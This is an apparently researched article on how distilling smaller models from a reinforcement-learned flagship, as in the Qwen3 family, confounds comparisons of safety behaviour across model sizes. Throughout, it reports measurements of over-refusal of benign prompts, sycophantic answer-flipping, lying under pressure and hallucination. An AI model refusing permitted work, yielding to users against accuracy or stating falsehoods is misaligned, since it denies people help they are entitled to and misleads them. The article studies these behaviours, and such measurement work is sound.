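# Post-training distillation in smaller models and its effect on safety trends across model sizes

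## Post-training distillation and comparisons across model sizes

Post-training distillation turns a raw language model into an assistant by training it to imitate an existing assistant. Some developers use it for the smaller models in a family (the models of one generation, released in several sizes). They train the flagship, the largest or most capable model, for longer with reinforcement learning. Distilling the smaller models saves a lot of computing, but it complicates a common kind of safety research that compares models within a family to find trends with size.

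A developer might train a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) using reinforcement learning, and train three smaller models, with 1, 4 and 14 billion parameters, to copy it, which is called distillation. If the share of harmless requests declined fell with each increase in size, a chart of the four models would not show whether the largest model's result came from its size or its training method, though readers would naturally conclude that bigger models are better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. At least one real family mixes the two methods. Alibaba used reinforcement learning for two Qwen3 models and distillation for six.

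The training method in this chart is a possible confounder, a factor that varies with size and also affects the measured behavior. Someone who compares the models in this family as if only size differed will attribute any effect of the training method to size.

### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not been specifically trained to answer questions or decline them. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant.

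The simplest post-training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to make each token of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a human, an automatic checker or a separate reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In distillation, a student model learns to match the text or the probabilities of a teacher model, instead of learning from scores or human-written answers. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that a teacher wrote is therefore also distillation. A training recipe combines several of these methods with particular data, teachers and rewards.

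A developer can train a model to refuse requests for, say, bomb instructions by writing example refusals, by rewarding refusals, or by having a small model learn them from a larger one. In the last case, the developer doesn't have to decide separately which requests the small model should refuse.

### What the vertical axis measures

A single refusal rate doesn't distinguish between declining harmful requests and declining harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models, using judge models to classify every answer as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. It measured over-refusal as the share of benign prompts a model refused, and harmful compliance as the share of toxic prompts it answered with unsafe content. The two rates had almost no correlation across the models (−0.03). On one benchmark of borderline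 prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the benign ones and complied harmfully with 0.3% of the toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and complied harmfully with 29.7%. Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. The choice of judge also affected the results, much more for harmful compliance than for over-refusal.

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Researchers test for it either by including the user's opinion with the question and checking whether the answer moves toward it, or by objecting after the model has answered. The usual score is a flip rate, the share of answers that change. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) ran about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models, comparing each with a control that deleted only the user's follow-up line. On moral questions, the models' ranking under stated opinions was almost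 unrelated to their ranking under bare objections, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. GPT-5-mini moved 38 points under a fairly confident opinion and under 5 points under a hedged objection. A flip rate also doesn't distinguish a model that corrects a mistake from one that gives in to the user.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that a model's answer flips only when the user's claim shifts the probabilities by more than the lead that answer had. This further complicates comparisons across sizes, because if bigger models are surer of their answers, they will flip less even when the user's claim shifts their probabilities just as much.

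A model is honest if it says what it believes and admits what it doesn't know, even if its beliefs are wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by asking about the same fact under two conditions. Neutral questions, repeated to check consistency, establish what the model believes. A pressure prompt, such as a request for misleading publicity, then gives the model a reason to state something false. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, even if the statement is true. Evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief do not count as lies. A small model could therefore look fairly honest partly because it knows too little to have stable beliefs it could contradict.

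Hallucination is stating unsupported content as fact, and it can happen without any dishonesty. *HAD* (2025) defines it as output that appears credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the supplied context. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) gives judge models a narrower definition, under which a claim must contradict the reference answer or itself, or be false in a specific, checkable detail, so a wrong but vague answer does not count as a hallucination.

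A model's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on how often it declines to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorts answers into aligned, hallucinated and abstained. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave aligned answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and abstained on roughly 31%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and abstained on under 3%. Since the two models are almost the same size and showed about equal knowledge, the difference lies in their tendency to abstain, which is the kind of behavior post-training is meant to shape.

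### Off-policy and on-policy distillation

Training a student model on a teacher's probabilities goes back to Hinton and colleagues in 2015, and Kim and Rush extended it in 2016 to whole sequences of teacher-written text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the development of distillation from this work to MiniLLM and GKD, two methods that train the student on text it writes itself.

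In off-policy distillation, the developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student on the stored answers. The student learns to predict each token of an answer from the prompt and the teacher's preceding tokens. If the developer has access to the teacher's full probabilities, the student can use those as its target at each position. Otherwise, the text alone is enough, because sampled answers estimate the same distribution.

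A student model trained on a teacher's outputs practices only in contexts the teacher reaches. Once deployed, it continues from its own words, including its mistakes, and it has not been trained to recover from mistakes the teacher would not have made. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an essay from an AI company that sells model-training tools, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose board positions a novice will rarely reach. The essay also cites a 2023 finding by Gudibande and colleagues that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. This combination is particularly bad for hallucination because the student may state false claims confidently.

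On-policy distillation has the student write and the teacher grade:

1. The student writes an answer, or part of one, to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that text in a single pass, which yields the probability the teacher would have given to each token the student chose. The teacher writes nothing itself.
3. At each token, the training program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. A positive difference means the student should choose this token more often here, and a negative one less often.
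4. The program updates the student, which then writes new answers, and the loop starts again.

This is the lightest version, which scores only the token the student picked. Other versions compare the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary or over the few most likely tokens.

Thinking Machines shows one graded answer to a question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer drew no penalty because it was entirely predictable from what the student had already written. On-policy distillation grades each step in its context, so the penalty for a mistake is largest where the reasoning first goes wrong.

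### Forward and reverse KL

To train a student toward a teacher, a developer needs a number for how far apart their probabilities are. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it comes in two directions. Write T(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and S(v) for the student's, and sum over the vocabulary:

Forward KL = Σ T(v) · ln( T(v) / S(v) )

Reverse KL = Σ S(v) · ln( S(v) / T(v) )

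For example, at a single position where the answer can go only two ways, the teacher might give refusing a probability of 0.9 and complying 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5.

Forward KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

Reverse KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

(A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.) The reverse figure is larger because it weights each disagreement by the student's own probability, and the student gives a 50% probability to compliance, which the teacher gives only 10%. In the sampled version above, if the student refuses, the log difference is ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59, and training reinforces the refusal. If it complies, the difference is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and training discourages compliance almost three times as strongly. The average over the student's two equally likely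 choices is −0.51, the negative of the reverse KL.

If the student instead overshoots, with 0.99 on refusing and 0.01 on complying, forward KL is about 0.14 and reverse KL about 0.07, so forward KL is now the larger. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) states the general rule. Forward KL penalizes a student for leaving out what the teacher sometimes does, so the student spreads its probability to cover everything. Reverse KL penalizes a student for doing what the teacher would not, so the student concentrates on the teacher's main behavior. *PolicyAlign* (2026), a method for training models to follow a written safety policy, uses reverse KL because keeping the student from putting probability on answers that break the policy matters more than covering every acceptable answer.

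If the student can match the teacher exactly, both directions of KL give the teacher's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that the choice matters only when student and teacher differ appreciably, for instance because the student is too small to reproduce the teacher. Suppose a small student cannot distinguish a dangerous prompt from a harmless one that looks dangerous, so it refuses both with the same probability. The teacher refuses the dangerous prompt with probability 0.99 and the harmless one with probability 0.5. If the prompts are equally common, forward KL is lowest when the student's refusal probability is about 0.75, the average of the teacher's two. Reverse KL is lowest at about 0.91, because it heavily penalizes complying with the dangerous prompt. This example is hypothetical, but it shows how the choice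 of KL direction could affect over-refusal.

The direction of the KL divergence and the author of the training text are separate choices, although people often conflate them. Zucchet and Linderman varied them independently while distilling from a larger teacher, and found that the direction affected the student's entropy (how widely it spreads its probabilities) more than the choice of author did. The lower entropy that people associate with on-policy distillation comes from reverse KL, not from the student writing its own text. A recipe that mentions only "KL divergence" therefore omits the direction, which may affect behavior.

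### Why developers distill

Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward per attempt, so a model that writes two thousand tokens and gets the wrong answer learns that the attempt failed, but not where. Distillation gives a signal at every token. According to Thinking Machines, the amount of information a model learns per attempt grows with the number of tokens under distillation but stays fixed under reinforcement learning.

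Thinking Machines tested how much compute distillation saves. It trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the same base model. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps to reach its final level, and distillation reached it in under 10. Because distillation also used shorter texts and smaller batches, Thinking Machines estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less compute overall. The comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but a developer with a flagship model has already done that training and can use the flagship to teach every smaller model in the family.

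Thinking Machines also tested instruction following, which is closer to refusal and sycophancy than mathematics is. It trained the assistant Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. Training on the documents alone cut the model's instruction-following score from 85% to 45%, while a mixture with 30% chat data held the score at 79%. The company then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on general prompts unrelated to the documents. The score rose to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge. On-policy distillation can therefore transfer general behavior as well as problem-solving skill. However, the teacher and student here had the same size and origin, which is the easiest possible match.

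### When on-policy distillation works

Distilling from a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. In experiments on mathematics, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found two conditions for successful distillation, which they report in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

The student and teacher need compatible thinking patterns, which in practice means that they favor many of the same next tokens. The researchers distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. One was the released Qwen3-4B, and the other was a model they made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 4B base model. The student did better with the researchers' own teacher, whose preferred tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start. The overlap became similar for both teachers later in training,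 but the performance gap remained. Results with the released teacher improved when the student was first trained by off-policy distillation on 200,000 of that teacher's answers, which is a good technical reason for running off-policy distillation first.

The teacher must also have capabilities that the student has not already learned, beyond a higher score. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same pipeline as its 1.5-billion-parameter student produced little improvement, while a 7B teacher with additional reinforcement learning produced a lot. In a reverse test, Li and colleagues distilled a 1.5B model that had improved through reinforcement learning toward its own earlier version, and it lost all the gains. It fell to the same level when the teacher was a 7B model from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student.

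It is less clear what the "something new" is, but it does not seem to be correct answers. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built one training set from problems that both of a student's candidate teachers solved, and another from problems that both failed. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Teacher | Trained on problems both teachers failed | Trained on problems both teachers solved |
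|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B (further reinforcement learning) | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B (same recipe as student) | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math (further reinforcement learning) | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B (same recipe as student) | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Yang and colleagues think that part of what the student learns is when to keep several continuations open during reasoning. When they imposed a successful teacher's pattern of uncertainty on an unsuccessful teacher, without changing the unsuccessful teacher's preferred tokens, the student improved. If students learn refusals the way they learn mathematics, which neither group tested, a student would adopt its teacher's general way of handling doubtful requests, whether good or bad, rather than a list of correct verdicts.

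The signal also weakens as answers get longer. When Li and colleagues had a teacher take over partway through a student's solution, the teacher's accuracy advantage fell from 0.37 after 1,000 tokens of the student's text to 0.02 after 16,000. This probably matters little for refusals, which tend to show in the opening words. It could matter more for sycophancy in a long conversation, where the teacher has to evaluate a history it would not have produced.

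### Training method as a confounder

A training method can distort a size trend only if it changes behavior among models of the same size. There is good evidence that post-training does this for sycophancy. Yao and colleagues compared 13 open checkpoints (saved versions of a model) of 7 or 8 billion parameters, running from base models to finished releases. When a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, the base models largely kept their answers, and every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its own base did. However, every base model already deferred to claims placed inside the question. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which draws on checkpoints from 30 open lineages, likewise finds that the stage at which a model acquires its pattern of yielding depends on the training recipe. Both results show that post-training can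 change sycophancy scores, but neither compares distillation with reinforcement learning, so they leave open how far these two methods differ.

The evidence on refusal is weaker. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behavior across several generations and sizes varied less within a model family than between families, which they take to suggest that post-training goals matter more than scale. However, they compared only a few generations, and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

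Ren and colleagues plot 27 models from five developers against training compute. Accuracy rises strongly with compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) and honesty falls (−0.60). They attribute the honesty scores largely to design decisions and fine-tuning. That is plausible, but the chart cannot confirm it because the developers use different recipes at every level of compute. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists entangled modeling choices as a standard fault in comparisons between systems and recommends designs that isolate one factor at a time.

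Sometimes a statistical adjustment can stand in for such a design. Al Hasan and Biswas faced a confounder when they compared refusals across demographic groups, because some groups appeared more often in toxic prompts, which models refuse more. So they computed each group's refusal rate separately for toxic and benign prompts, then averaged the two with the same weights for every group. This works because every group appears in both kinds of prompt. Reweighting the imaginary family's four data points would not work, because the family has no distilled 200-billion model and no 4-billion model with full reinforcement learning.

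If the chart left out the flagship, all the remaining models would have been trained with the same method, but the chart would lose its most interesting point. Even then, the trend among the distilled models might differ from the one reinforcement learning would have produced. A 1-billion-parameter student will generally end up further from its teacher than a 14-billion-parameter one, and the direction of the KL divergence can affect behavior because of that gap. The effect of size on refusal may therefore depend on how the developer trained the range of models.

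## Qwen3 used reinforcement learning for two models and distillation for six

The Qwen3 family is similar to the imaginary one above but has more models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes all eight. Six are dense models, which use every parameter for every token, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters and activates 3 billion at a time. The flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion and activates 22 billion.

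All eight Qwen3 models went through the same three pretraining stages, on about 36 trillion tokens, but their post-training differed. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B went through four post-training stages, two of them reinforcement learning. The other six learned from larger models through what the Qwen team calls strong-to-weak distillation. A plot of a behavior across the dense models therefore includes five distilled models and one, the largest, that went through full reinforcement learning.

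### Four stages for the 32B and the 235B

The cold start teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. The Qwen team collected problems in mathematics, coding, logic and science that came with verified answers or test cases. It used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove problems that were hard to verify or that the older model could solve without reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. The team removed solutions with wrong answers, guesswork, heavy repetition or mixed languages, and fine-tuned on a small selection of the rest.

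The two large models also learn from text that QwQ-32B wrote, which is off-policy distillation. But they get only a little distillation before a lot of other training, whereas the six smaller models are distilled throughout post-training.

In the next stage, reasoning RL, the team rewarded correct solutions to 3,995 problems, each with an automatic check. Over 170 training steps, the flagship's score on AIME'24 (30 problems from an American mathematics contest) rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. The team mentions nothing related to refusals in this stage.

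At that point the model always reasoned before answering. Thinking mode fusion used supervised fine-tuning to add a non-thinking mode, which users can select with a flag. For the thinking examples, the team took the model's own answers to the cold-start problems and kept the good ones. The non-thinking examples covered coding, mathematics, instruction following, translation, creative writing, question answering and role-play, and the team doesn't say who or what wrote them. This is the first stage that includes ordinary conversation, so it is also the first that could plausibly have included examples of refusals.

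The last stage, general RL, covered more than 20 tasks with three sources of reward. Fixed rules scored whatever a program can check, such as formatting. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored some answers against a reference answer. For open-ended requests, the team trained a reward model on human preference data, with the stated goals of helpfulness, engagement and style. The rewards also covered following instructions and using tools. To reduce hallucination, they favored accurate answers in tasks where the model answers from supplied documents.

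The Qwen team mentions no reward for harmlessness or correct refusals. It says it labeled pretraining text for safety, among other attributes. Its post-training benchmarks include a group called "alignment tasks", but these measure instruction following, human preference and writing quality. The team reports no refusal, sycophancy or honesty scores for models of any size.

Qwen3 may still have had safety training, since human preference data often includes harmful requests and a reward model trained on such data could have given higher scores to refusals. But outsiders can't tell which stage taught the 32B model to refuse, or how much refusal behavior the small models could have copied.

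### Two phases of distillation for the other six

In the off-policy phase, the team trained the students on answers that teacher models had written in both thinking and non-thinking modes, to give them basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch modes. In the on-policy phase, each student wrote its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities toward those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, by minimizing the KL divergence. The teachers must have been through at least the third stage, because they had no non-thinking mode before it.

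The Qwen team doesn't say which teacher trained which student. If the 14B learned from the flagship and the 4B from the 32B, for example, the two students could behave differently because their teachers did. The team also doesn't give the direction of the KL divergence, which could affect over-refusal in the smallest students. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, notes that the team doesn't specify whether it compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary or only over some tokens. According to Zhang, the report on DeepSeek-V4, another developer's model, does specify reverse KL over the full vocabulary.

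For refusal, the most important missing detail is probably which prompts the Qwen team used. On-policy distillation corrects a student only in the situations that its prompts lead to. If the prompts included many harmful and borderline requests, the students were trained directly to refuse as their teachers do. If they included none, the students' refusals must have come from the off-policy phase, from pretraining, or from generalizing from unrelated examples.

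### Distillation against reinforcement learning at 8B

The Qwen team compared the two methods at one size. It took an 8B checkpoint that had finished off-policy distillation and trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation. Both runs used only mathematics and coding problems.

| 8B model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
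|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on all five tests (two mathematics contests, a set of competition problems, coding, and graduate-level science questions), using about a tenth of the computing. The Qwen team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, but the evidence for this is thinner. The share of AIME'24 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0% with reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% with distillation, and AIME'25 showed a similar rise. Each contest has 30 problems, so each rise amounts to one extra problem.

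Reinforcement learning and distillation differed by 6.8 points on AIME'24, more than the 5.4 points between the released 8B and 32B models on the same test (76.0 and 81.4). A difference in training method can therefore be as large as the differences that people attribute to size.

This experiment holds the size and the starting point fixed, so the same design could isolate the effect of the recipe on safety behavior. But the training included no requests that a model should refuse and no users with mistaken opinions, and the team didn't test either copy on these, so the results provide no evidence about refusal or honesty. The reinforcement learning run was also much narrower than the four stages that the large models went through.

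### A hallucination score for the 32B

CounterFactQA, an in-house test, is the closest the Qwen team comes to measuring one of the three behaviors. Its questions have false premises, which the model has to notice and avoid inventing an answer. The team ran this test and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, on Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages.

| Qwen3-32B after | CounterFactQA, thinking | CounterFactQA, non-thinking | IFEval, thinking | AIME'24, thinking |
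|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2, reasoning RL | 50.4 | – | 73.0 | 83.8 |
| Stage 3, thinking mode fusion | 61.3 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| Stage 4, general RL | 68.1 | 66.4 | 85.0 | 81.4 |

In thinking mode, the score rose by 17.7 points while the size stayed the same, so post-training clearly has a large effect on this kind of hallucination. But 10.9 of those points came with thinking mode fusion, a supervised fine-tuning stage that raised the score more than the reinforcement learning that followed it. "Full RL" covers four stages, including this one, so if the 32B turns out to hallucinate less than its students, reinforcement learning won't necessarily be the reason.

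The later stages also slightly lowered the model's AIME'24 and coding scores. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills, and says it accepted the lower scores to make the model more versatile.

The six students never ran these stages. Anything the stages taught about false premises could reach the students only through a teacher, and only if the distillation prompts brought it out. Instruction-following gains do seem to have got through. The 32B's IFEval score rose from 73.0 to 85.0 over stages 3 and 4, and the distilled 8B also scores 85.0. For CounterFactQA, the team reports no student's score, so it isn't known whether those gains got through as well. (Other researchers have measured hallucination across Qwen3's sizes with different tests, which a later section covers.)

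### How much of a trend the recipe could produce

It is possible to work out how far a recipe effect would distort a size trend in Qwen3. Suppose that some behavior, such as the percentage of false-premise questions a model catches, follows this equation:

behavior = a + b · log10(size) + c · R

R is 1 for a model trained with full RL and 0 for a distilled one. The coefficient b is the true effect of a tenfold increase in size, and c is the effect of full RL relative to distillation at the same size.

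Someone who ignores the recipe will fit a straight line to behavior against log10(size). The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of behavior and log size, divided by the variance of log size. Putting the equation above into that formula gives

naive slope = b + c · d, where d = Cov(log10 size, R) / Var(log10 size)

So d is the slope of a line fitted to R itself. It depends only on which models are in the chart and which of them had full RL, so anyone can calculate it without running any tests.

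For the six dense models, the logs of the sizes are −0.22, 0.23, 0.60, 0.90, 1.15 and 1.51, with a mean of 0.69. The squared distances from the mean sum to 1.97. Only the 32B has R = 1, so the covariance term equals its distance from the mean, 0.81. Dividing 0.81 by 1.97 gives d ≈ 0.41.

If size had no effect and full RL added 10 points, the five distilled models might each score 70 and the 32B model 80. A line fitted to these scores would rise by 4.1 points for every tenfold increase in size, from about 67.9 at 0.6B to 75.0 at 32B, and the correlation between log size and score would be 0.63. A reader who saw only the line and the correlation would reasonably conclude that the behavior improves with scale, even though the scores are the same from 0.6B to 14B. Plotting the individual points would show five equal scores and a jump at 32B.

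The choice of models matters a lot.

| Qwen3 models in the chart | d | Slope produced by a 10-point recipe effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six dense models, 0.6B to 32B | 0.41 | 4.1 points per tenfold increase |
| Four dense models, 4B to 32B | 1.06 | 10.6 |
| All eight, by total parameters | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| All eight, by activated parameters | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| Five distilled dense models, 0.6B to 14B | 0 | 0 |

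If a researcher drops the two smallest models, perhaps because they are too weak to give sensible answers, the bias more than doubles. The same 10-point jump is then spread over less than a tenfold increase in size.

Adding R to the regression achieves very little with the six dense models, because the 32B is the only one with R = 1 and the regression can fit it perfectly whatever it scores. The estimate of b comes entirely from the five distilled models, and c is the distance between the 32B and the line extended from those five. If the true effect of size changes between 14B and 32B, because the behavior levels off or suddenly improves, c will include that change as if the recipe had caused it. Adding the flagship provides a second model with full RL, but it also means extending the line to 235B and mixing dense models with mixture-of-experts ones.

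### Why the bias could go either way

The sign of c isn't predictable enough to assume that distillation makes the small models worse, and that the true effect of size is therefore smaller than it looks.

Suppose that, with full RL at every size, a 32B model would catch 80% of false-premise questions, and each tenfold reduction in size would lower that rate by 10 points. A 4B model would then catch 71%. If the 4B model is instead distilled and copies its teacher faithfully, it catches 80%, so c is 71 − 80 = −9 points. If every student copies this well, the measured trend is flat, even though smaller models would have caught fewer of these questions under full RL.

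Distillation could also work less well for smaller students. If students lose 20 points per tenfold reduction in size, the 4B catches only 62%, c is +9, and the measured trend is twice as steep as under full RL. In both cases the recipe effect grows as the student gets smaller, so a single value of c is a simplification. The 4.1-point example shows how large the problem is if the effect is constant, and real students may depart from it in either direction.

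In the Qwen team's 8B experiment, reinforcement learning scored 6.8 points below distillation on AIME'24. In thinking mode, the released models' IFEval scores from 0.6B to 32B are 59.2, 72.5, 81.9, 85.0, 85.4 and 85.0. These scores hint that, within one family, some distilled models can match the 32B, as faithful copying would predict, while the smallest fall well short. However, the 8B and 14B could also match the 32B because of a ceiling on what the test can measure, and without small models trained by full RL, there is no way to tell how far the 0.6B would have fallen short without distillation.

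*ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about imitation in the Qwen3 students. It measures how models reason through logic puzzles that require chains of 3 to 11 inference steps and use invented words, so that knowledge of the world doesn't help. Fu and colleagues split each answer into sentences at the punctuation marks, then used a language model to pick out the reflections, where the model being tested checks or reconsiders its work. A program then counted a reflection as effective only if a new or deeper correct inference followed soon after, for instance within the next five sentences.

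On the easier puzzles, the 4B and 8B reflected more often than the 32B, but their reflections were less useful. Quality fell steadily from the 32B through the 14B and 8B to the 4B. Fu and colleagues conclude that small students copy the form of their teacher's reasoning without the logic behind it. They put the threshold at about 14B and say the 14B keeps up with the 32B in quality of reflection and depth of reasoning.

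Their own results on the hardest puzzles, which take 11 steps to complete, don't fit that threshold very well. The 32B reached an average depth of 6.14, the 14B 4.90 and the 4B 4.38. The 14B was much closer to the 4B than to the 32B, even though it wrote more text than either.

The study also doesn't control for training method, because it includes no 4B or 8B model trained with full RL. Such a model might also produce empty reflections simply because it is small. A smaller problem is that Fu and colleagues treat the 32B as the teacher of all three students, which the Qwen team doesn't confirm. The finding is therefore good evidence that the small Qwen3 models reflect often and badly, but weaker evidence that distillation is the cause.

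If distillation is the reason, the direction of the bias would depend on what a test measures. The small students would look at least as careful as the 32B if the test counted reflections, but much worse if it measured whether the reflections helped. Something similar could happen with refusals, because the wording of a refusal is easy to copy but knowing which requests to refuse takes judgment. Refusal counts might show a flat trend across Qwen3 even if the models' accuracy in refusing the right requests showed a steep one. Nobody has shown this for refusals, but the possibility is a good reason to report over-refusal and harmful compliance separately when comparing distilled models.

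Distillation might also harm honesty. Zhang cites work which found that on-policy distillation can make a student more confident without improving its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. Since the smallest students know the least, this could make hallucination rise more steeply as models get smaller.

### The 30B-A3B against the 32B

Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was distilled, has nearly the same total size as Qwen3-32B, which had full reinforcement learning. Comparing them seems like a natural way to estimate c, and the distilled 14B model is a useful third point.

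| Test and mode | 32B, full RL | 30B-A3B, distilled | 14B, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, thinking | 68.4 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| AIME'24, thinking | 81.4 | 80.4 | 79.3 |
| IFEval, thinking | 85.0 | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| Arena-Hard, non-thinking | 92.8 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| Creative Writing v3, non-thinking | 78.3 | 68.1 | 73.1 |

In thinking mode, the two models are within three points of each other on these tests. In non-thinking mode, the gaps are wider on the two tests of open-ended answers. The 32B leads by 4.8 points on Arena-Hard, which measures agreement with human preferences, and by 10.2 points in creative writing. The reward model in general RL was also trained to predict human preferences on open-ended requests, so the behavior this reward produces may transfer poorly through distillation. If so, refusal style and sycophancy might transfer poorly as well, since a developer would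 probably shape them with the same kind of reward.

The comparison between the 30B-A3B and the 32B is limited evidence about the effect of distillation, because the models also differ in other ways. The 30B-A3B activates 3 billion parameters per token, while the 32B activates all 32 billion. According to the Qwen team, the 30B-A3B base model performs about as well as the 14B base model, so the 30B-A3B and the 32B weren't equally capable before post-training. The 30B-A3B and the 14B had the same distillation recipe, but their creative writing scores still differ by 5.0 points. Architecture or the undisclosed choice of teacher can therefore account for a gap about half as large as the one between the 30B-A3B and the 32B.

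I still expect the pair to be worth testing in a safety study, because the tests would be cheap to run and both models are public. If the two models refused the same requests at the same rates, a large effect from the training recipe would be less likely, although differences in architecture could still mask one. A gap between them would be hard to interpret.

### What changed in later Qwen models

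In July 2025, Alibaba revised the recipe for only some sizes, releasing new versions of the 235B and 30B models that each had one mode, thinking or non-thinking. Fu and colleagues tested both generations of the 235B on their hardest puzzles. The average depth rose from 8.54 to 10.54 in thinking mode and from 5.70 to 9.96 in non-thinking mode. The original 235B and the 32B had both reached about 5.7 in non-thinking mode, so new post-training added more than four steps, while a sevenfold increase in size had added none. Fu and colleagues suspect that training one model in both modes had interfered with its long reasoning. A chart that combines the July versions with the original small models adds another difference in recipe between sizes.

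Qwen3-VL, which also takes images and video, kept strong-to-weak distillation but changed its place in the recipe. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, distillation, and reinforcement learning. The distillation is for "lightweight" models, uses only text, and has the same two phases as in Qwen3. The Qwen team doesn't list the lightweight models, and it describes the reinforcement learning without dividing the family by size, so the small models probably had distillation and then reinforcement learning too. If so, the recipe differs less between small and large models than it did in Qwen3, and reinforcement learning may have overwritten some of what the small models copied from their teachers.

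The team says a little more about safety this time. It removed training examples that could lead to harmful content, and it lists factual accuracy, along with helpfulness and style, among the goals for open-ended requests. It still doesn't mention a reward for correct refusals. Because the distillation used only text, the students can't have directly copied how their teachers handle harmful images.

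Qwen has published less about how it trained the small Qwen3.5 models. In the Qwen3.5-9B model card, it describes reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments", but as a feature of Qwen3.5 in general. The card's overview of the 9B lists "Pre-training & Post-training" and names no teacher, so it is unclear whether the 9B was trained with that reinforcement learning directly or learned from a larger model that was.

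The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes training in more detail for the Omni models, which also handle audio. The Qwen team first trained specialist teachers from the Qwen3.5 base model, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in each teacher's domain. It then distilled their answers into a single model. A second stage, which the team calls on-policy distillation, closes the gap between the model's responses to spoken and written questions. The model answers the written version of a question, and that answer becomes the target for the spoken version. This differs from Qwen3's on-policy distillation because no larger teacher scores the student's tokens. A final round of reinforcement learning addresses problems in long conversations, such as switching language or drifting out of a persona. The report gives a single description of this training for both the larger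 Plus model and the smaller Flash model.

*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a similar recipe for a newer Flash model, using several specialist teachers followed by reinforcement learning. The specialists cover instruction following, reasoning, coding, agentic tasks, vision and audio, but the team names none for safety. One reward bears on honesty because, in long agentic tasks, it depends on what the model achieved rather than on the model's own report that it had finished.

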